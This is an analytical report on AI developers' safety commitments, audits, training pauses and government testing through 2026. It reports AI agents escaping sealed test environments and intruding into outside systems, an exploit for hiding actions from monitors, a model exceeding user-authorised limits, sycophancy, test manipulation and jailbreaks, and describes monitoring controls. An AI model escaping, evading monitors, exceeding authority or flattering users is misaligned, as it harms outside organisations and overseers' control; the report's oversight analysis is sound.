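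The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five companies answered a survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

The table sets the Index beside the two earlier audits.

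| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Index, winter 2025 | Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | None published | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | None published | D- | D- |
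| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None published | D | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | Not graded | F |

Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul promise, but two years later the Index still recommended that they publish a full framework. The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of far more capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause. These four were among the six companies whose frameworks had contained the central parts of the Seoul promise.

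The Index is better read as expert opinion than as measurement. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The indicators include whether a company took part in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a sponsor of SB 53.

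Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 missed a C+ by 0.02, and the institute had added two indicators since the winter, on major incidents and military use. All three audits ranked Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top, but the audits rely on many of the same published documents, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent inspections would be.

### Three disputed releases

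The Midas Project, Gallagher's organisation, looks for cases where a company released a model in apparent breach of its own framework, which is closer to a test of conduct. It campaigns against self-regulation, but it put its complaints to the companies, and their replies matter in judging each case.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is about whether the model's "High" cybersecurity rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with that rating. On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI's defence is that the safeguards against misalignment were meant only for models capable of long autonomous work. Even if that was the intention, those safeguards would then depend on an ability that OpenAI says it has no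 robust way to test for.

Google's case concerns Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning. An update on 12 February 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further evaluations that confirmed the update was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a published summary of a model and its tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

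Her inference is plausible but unproven. Google's first answer is the larger problem, because a jump of that size seems to require new evaluations whichever model produced it. If the second answer is true, Google may have kept its promise, but outsiders had no published results they could use to check.

xAI's case is the clearest because the rule contained a number. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models do. Unless the framework made an exception for coding models, xAI broke its own rule. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored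 49%, just inside the limit.

Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. They also report that Grok 4 exceeded cybersecurity thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that xAI left those thresholds out of the final version.

A numerical threshold makes a breach easy to see, so xAI's failure is partly a result of writing a more precise rule than its competitors did. Companies that expect outsiders to check their promises have a reason to word them loosely.

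### Did the summits change anything?

At the Seoul summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly promised what they already planned to do. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the summit, perhaps with the summit in mind.

There is some evidence that the promise itself influenced the nine companies that published a framework only after the summit. Without the February deadline, xAI would have had little reason to publish a draft with placeholders. Cohere's framework leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI on the grounds that research on these dangers is too immature. A company with such doubts would probably not have written a frontier safety policy unprompted.

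The main rival explanation is the EU's AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so a developer selling in Europe would soon have needed a similar framework anyway. Companies that never signed at Seoul could help separate the two causes, but there are few to compare. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework, but both are Chinese companies under different regulation.

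The later frameworks are also weaker, with the nine later companies averaging 16% on Stelling and colleagues' scale, compared with 29% for the three early ones. This would be expected if some companies wrote a framework mainly because they had promised to. The Seoul commitments probably led to several documents that would otherwise have come later or not at all, but the evidence that they changed decisions about models is much weaker. For example, xAI's new rule did not stop a release one week after the company published the rule.

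Government testing is a better example of new conduct. Before November 2023, the United States had no safety institute for OpenAI and Anthropic to share models with. The companies' testing agreements fulfilled a promise from the White House commitments, but also depended on the government creating a body that could do the testing.

### Monitoring the 2026 Accord

The White House never set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments. It has done somewhat more with the Accord. On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and set dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

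- By 31 December, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, must also report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

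None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so no one could yet measure compliance. The announced milestones do not include publishing the auditors' findings. If the companies keep the reports private, outsiders will be able to tell that each company hired an auditor but not whether its controls worked.

The Accord also does not specify who is qualified to audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), asks for rules that would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both have a commercial interest, and Desai's company sells AI assurance, but their concern is reasonable, since California's legislators thought AI auditors needed rules on independence and conflicts of interest.

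Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that, on the day of the signing, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was nevertheless considering giving the Accord legal force. Until it does, a company that misses a deadline risks little more than embarrassment, though one that falsely claims to have met it might face action under existing laws against deceptive practices.

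## Cases in which developers delayed, restricted or paused a system

Besides making promises, developers have sometimes withheld models, released them with extra restrictions, or paused training. These decisions are the best evidence that developers produce safeguards themselves, because most required the company to give up sales, computing power or time. However, those made from August 2026 onwards came after companies' own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

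| Date | Decision | What the company held back | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages | The larger versions of the model | Full release in November 2019 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 | Answers that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction | Model released the same day |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology | Answers that could help someone make biological weapons | Product released the same day |
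| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | General access to the model | A successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, released in June |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a training pause | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Hold on the largest run ends on 28 August |
| August 2026 | Anthropic announces a suspension of cyber tests and some training | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Training pause lasts several weeks |
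| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Both resume on 1 October |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | OpenAI abandons the October date |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Early training | Training due in January 2027 |

### Before any known harm

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 because it thought people could use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Most of the outside pressure was against the delay. Researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and preventing others from checking its work, and two computer science graduates published their own replica in August. OpenAI wasn't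 selling GPT-2, so the delay cost it little money, and the claim that the model was too dangerous to release was also good publicity.

In the two decisions of 2025, safety frameworks worked roughly as METR intended. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could. The protections included filters on what users asked and what the model answered, and tighter security for the model's weights. OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It applied the safeguards for a "High" rating although it had no definitive evidence that the product would help a novice cause severe biological harm.

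Both companies had made the Seoul commitments, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were about to begin, so they had some outside reasons to act, though no law yet required these particular protections. The burden was modest. Each company paid to run the filters and annoyed some legitimate biologists, but still launched on schedule.

Anthropic gave up more when it restricted access to Mythos, a finished product that customers wanted. The model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50, according to the Future of Life Institute. Selling Mythos to everyone would have helped attackers exploit the flaws before software makers could repair them. Anthropic restricted access voluntarily, which makes Mythos the strongest case for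 developers acting on their own. The US government intervened only later, with a directive that blocked foreign access to Mythos and Fable.

### After the intrusions of 2026

OpenAI's August pause had two causes, which OpenAI partly separates in its account. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. The agents had also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework.

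OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the intrusion, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. Because of the Astra finding, OpenAI must also monitor the model whenever it uses tools, including outside training and tests.

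OpenAI's two-week pause is harder to attribute to one cause. It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the latest models intended for release, while smaller-scale training continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that frontier companies were then under increased scrutiny because their models had escaped from tests. Public embarrassment may therefore have encouraged the pause, but the changes that followed were too expensive and specific to be mainly for show.

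Before the intrusion, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that gave tools to its more capable models. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total.

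The breach is a well-documented cause of these safeguards, since OpenAI admits the earlier gap and describes what it changed. The Future of Life Institute had already identified a related weakness, using evidence from before the breach. It recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before, not after, it began using them widely. OpenAI might have introduced some of the controls for Astra anyway, but the breach made them urgent.

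OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the August pause. Another escape occurred on 20 September despite the new controls, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models again.

This pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI moved training and testing into offline environments, described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before training resumed on 1 October. It also says it found no easy way for agents to have reached the internet while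 evading its monitors.

The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

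Anthropic's suspension had a similar cause. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and had then entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed three such intrusions at the end of July. A month later, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments. Stopping the tests was a sensible response to their poor isolation, but it also meant that Anthropic learned less about its models' abilities during the suspension.

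OpenAI's decision to give up a planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra was partly preventive and partly reactive. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, and the company acted before this model had caused any known harm. But the decision came within days of the September escape, when ignoring a similar warning would have been unusually hard to defend. Anthropic's November delay was also mixed, because it followed months of incidents but concerned a model that did not yet exist.

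The preventive decisions up to April 2026 mostly concerned how customers might use a model, while the later ones concerned what models might do inside the companies during training and testing. Developers' early frameworks had concentrated on release, and the companies spent heavily on the earlier stages only when intrusions forced them to.

These pauses were also much shorter than the one some companies say they would support. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal depends on several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. None of the companies promised to stop first or defined what would start or end the pause. OpenAI and Anthropic have each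 stopped alone for a few weeks to fix a specific problem, but this is weak evidence of whether they would stop alone for a year.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" could watch a model during training and question the staff responsible for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same that day.

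Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why embedding outside evaluators in AI companies would be useful. Outside testers usually received the final version of a model shortly before release, so they could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work, but the intrusions of 2026 support the argument.

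Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluation partner within a week. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture was an awkward choice because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter cited by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

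The agreement with METR is closer to the original pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had started receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

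Other evaluators have more limited terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks. By October, after some negotiation, Anthropic had carried out its pledge with one evaluator.

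OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors:

- Apollo Research is checking whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It also plans to test the company's monitors.
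- Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests, during a six-week pilot that it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This access is substantial but narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired. Korbak had been the technical contact for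 the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Under its terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the resulting gaps affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

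Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because assessors who can talk only to approved staff do not have the access of an ordinary employee.

Sources disagree about why OpenAI went ahead. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the programme to political pressure. The White House Accord called for outside assessment, and California sued OpenAI the same week. Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing the company. Altman made the original pledge 17 days before the Accord was signed, so the Accord can't have caused it. Amodei's pledge is the more obvious cause because Altman was answering it. The Accord may still have affected the result, since OpenAI presented its narrower programme as support for the Accord's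 commitments, which don't require employee-like access.

### Launches that went ahead

The same developers have also released models despite warnings. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers said that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, felt slightly off. Users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI launched it. The updated model flattered users excessively and was too ready to validate their doubts and impulses, so OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company admitted this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's framework had no threshold for flattery, so the testers' concerns did not trigger any action under it. A threshold would not have guaranteed action either, as the disputes over Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex show.

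In other cases outsiders had little chance to give a warning. METR and Apollo assessed the original GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released its text version, according to the *GPT-4o system card*. METR had limited time to test two later OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and noted that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. Because METR did not advise against the launch, this is evidence that the check was rushed, not that OpenAI ignored a warning.

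Staff concerns did not stop the GPT-4o update in 2025, but they helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. The intrusions between those two decisions may have given OpenAI's safety researchers more influence. Two cases are too few to establish this, especially because an agent that exceeds its authority is more alarming than a chatbot that flatters people, which could also explain the different outcomes.

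### Decisions outsiders don't see

A list of announced pauses cannot show how often developers choose safety over speed, because companies have little reason to announce that a team asked for another month of testing and management refused. If one company considers delaying 20 models and delays two, while another considers delaying two and delays both, each would have two delays to announce.

Developers also control much of what outsiders can report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, then approved which non-public details METR could disclose. This arrangement probably gave METR more access than it would otherwise have had, but it also let the companies keep embarrassing decisions out of the public version.

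A smaller error in the other direction occurs when a company quietly postpones a model for safety reasons and outsiders take it for an ordinary delay or never hear of the model. Rejected proposals to delay a model are still likely to be harder to find than successful ones, because a company eventually has to explain a delay to customers and investors.

Internal messages would be the most useful evidence of rejected proposals, but OpenAI withheld Slack from its assessors. Apollo can examine whether a model tried to escape its controls and still not learn that someone had proposed stopping the training run a week earlier. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators should be able to follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys models. If METR uses its access to follow those decisions, it could report how often Anthropic's staff asked for a delay and how often they got one.

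## Who invented technical safeguards and who tested them

Anthropic postponed the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which filter prompts and answers, fell short of its own standard. Amodei gave this reason in an essay quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Company researchers developed most of the classifiers now in use. Companies also played a large part in developing the other main technical safeguards, often building on university work. Government institutes have found weaknesses in these safeguards that developers then fixed, but there is no documented case of an institute stopping a release.

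### Five safeguards and where they came from

Training on human feedback shapes how a model behaves. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the main model towards answers the second one scores highly. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas were training simple software agents on human ratings by 2009. The version used for language models comes largely from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper mainly by OpenAI and DeepMind staff. OpenAI used this method in 2022 to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and it is now common across the industry.

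A model that does what people ask is also easier to sell, so companies would probably have developed this technique even without concern for safety. Its main weakness is the ratings, which Bengio and colleagues describe as sometimes inconsistent, incomplete or systematically flawed. People tend to approve of flattery, for example, and OpenAI trained its flattering GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

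Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not reliably stop attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite developers' own figures, up to July 2025, in which attackers using specially written inputs got round safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Classifiers add a second barrier. These separate models check the user's prompt, the main model's answer or both, and can block either. OpenAI offered one to outside programmers in 2022, and Meta published another, Llama Guard, in 2023. Anthropic published its version in January 2025. It trains the classifier on examples of allowed and forbidden content, which a language model generates from written rules.

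Removing dangerous material from the training data keeps a model from learning it in the first place. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the data for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. For text, one of the best tests is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. They removed material on biological threats, then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens of such material. The models resisted the retraining, although they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

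This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Bengio and colleagues report that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques that remove knowledge after training. Filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against offensive language, and nobody can check every document in a huge dataset. It can also remove valuable skills, since the coding ability that customers want is also useful for cyberattacks. OpenAI filtered the data for the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Developers disclose too little about their training data to show how common filtering was in 2026.

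Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in a model's output. In 2023, University of Maryland researchers published a method in which software uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then nudges the model towards the favoured ones. If half the tokens are favoured at each step, an ordinary passage of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of 7. A passage with 140 would almost certainly be watermarked. Google DeepMind built a different text watermark, SynthID, and introduced it in Gemini in 2024.

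Provenance labels instead attach a signed record to a file, showing which software made or edited it. A coalition that included Adobe, Microsoft, Intel and the BBC began developing the main standard in 2021. China requires labelling, but use elsewhere is uneven. Bengio and colleagues warn that fairly simple processing can remove, forge or degrade these signals. They are therefore more useful for tracing content when nobody is trying to hide its origin.

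Published model documentation also came largely from company researchers. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed that developers publish a short account of a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. The longer documents that frontier developers now publish also cover dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 made this practice a legal duty by requiring developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. These documents help outsiders notice when a company skipped a test, but they don't make a model safer on their own.

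### Corporate and academic shares of safety research

Universities produced about two-thirds of the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The study compared six American universities with five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The researchers used a language model to help identify the safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

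The first row below counts whole papers. The other rows divide each paper among its authors, so if two of a paper's four authors are from OpenAI, OpenAI gets half the paper and half its citations.

| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations of all those papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Papers on medical uses | 9 | 53 |
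| Papers on misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |

Universities wrote more papers, but company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety, compared with 12% for universities.

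A single paper can change these totals substantially. The data apparently omits OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and would have raised the company's total by almost three-quarters. Strauss and colleagues also undercount Meta, because they did not collect papers from its website. Citations indicate which research others use, but not who had the original idea, and Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies often refine concepts that began in universities. The sample also excludes nonprofits, government institutes and universities outside the United States, so it would miss much of the work by METR or UK AISI.

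The study's main criticism is that companies concentrate on models before release and neglect what happens when people use them. Only 4% of company papers, and 6% of university papers, covered risky uses or effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, the subject of the new companion chatbot laws. Only four papers in the database dealt with content moderation and filtering, so there is little public research on how one of the industry's main safeguards performs in practice.

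Strauss and colleagues found papers on these subjects by searching titles and abstracts for certain words, which will have missed some. They also campaign for researchers to get access to company data. Still, their explanation is plausible, because companies hold the records of how people use their products, and publishing evidence of harm could expose them to lawsuits. An earlier study by Oscar Delaney and colleagues found a similar emphasis in company research, but the two studies are only partly independent because Strauss and colleagues reused some of the earlier data.

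### What the government institutes do

UK AISI and CAISI test models for dangerous capabilities and try to bypass their safeguards. Britain set up its institute in 2023. Developers give it access to models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department, and focuses on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

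CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* says CAISI had also renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers can supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers see what a model could do if its safeguards failed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

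CAISI also writes guidance. In October 2026, it worked with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to publish ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security controls. The advice includes giving agents only the access they need, being able to shut them down quickly, and assuming that they will often find and exploit misconfigurations. OpenAI had already adopted offline training environments and broader monitoring, so its own intrusions explain those changes better than the guidance does. In November, CAISI asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, in NIST's *Towards Best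 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### The testing order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a second, more secret route for government testing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a government review period before release. Developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine a model, but they don't have to take part. The Miami Herald's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement".

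Tom's Hardware reported in early May that the administration was considering compulsory review instead. Some officials publicly compared the idea to a Food and Drug Administration for AI. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, mentions reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives had phoned him.

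Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* finds that both the abandoned May draft and the signed order called for voluntary testing and expressly excluded licensing. So the executives' calls may explain why Trump narrowed or delayed the order, but not why testing stayed voluntary, because the administration had settled that before the draft reached him.

*President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for designing the voluntary scheme. The White House finalised the scheme that month but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CBS News also reports that OpenAI submitted Astra for testing. Because the scheme is unpublished, outsiders cannot compare the tests with its requirements.

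The order also reduced what the public learns from CAISI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented the order, and to take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

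### Weaknesses that developers fixed

The clearest cases in which a developer changed a safeguard because of an institute's finding are from 2025. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, which OpenAI published that September, describes two previously unknown weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent. Combined with another kind of attack, they could have let someone control the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the weaknesses could not be exploited. After CAISI showed otherwise, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI described the joint work in its own announcement, so the evidence doesn't come only from OpenAI, which has an interest in looking responsive.

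UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse over several months and sent the company more than a dozen reports. The testers had access to unreleased versions of the safeguards and to models without the usual refusals. OpenAI says the reports led to changes in its product, policy enforcement, and classifier training.

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers, including unreleased early versions. Among other problems, they found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works for many different dangerous requests. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. This is stronger evidence of influence than a general statement that testing was useful, because Anthropic identifies both the weakness and the change.

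UK AISI's figures suggest that such safeguards have improved. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, the time its experts needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The institute's reports to developers, the companies' testing and the growing danger of their models may each have contributed to that improvement, but two models are too few to separate these causes.

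Published fixes, like announced pauses, probably overstate how often developers act on a warning. Secrecy also hides some successes, especially in classified tests. Outsiders have had less evidence of either kind since CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026.

### Whether an institute has stopped a release

Neither institute has the legal power to block a model, so they can only report a danger to the developer or to other parts of government. In November 2024, for example, the two institutes published joint tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had carried out before Anthropic released it in October. The American testers had got round the built-in safeguards in most cases. This did not prevent the launch, though going ahead was not necessarily reckless, because the model was much less capable than those of 2026.

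The US government came closest to stopping a release in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate.

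Researchers at Amazon found the weakness that led to the order, according to *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls* (John, 2026). They got a model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that similar requests worked on less powerful models, including its competitors'.

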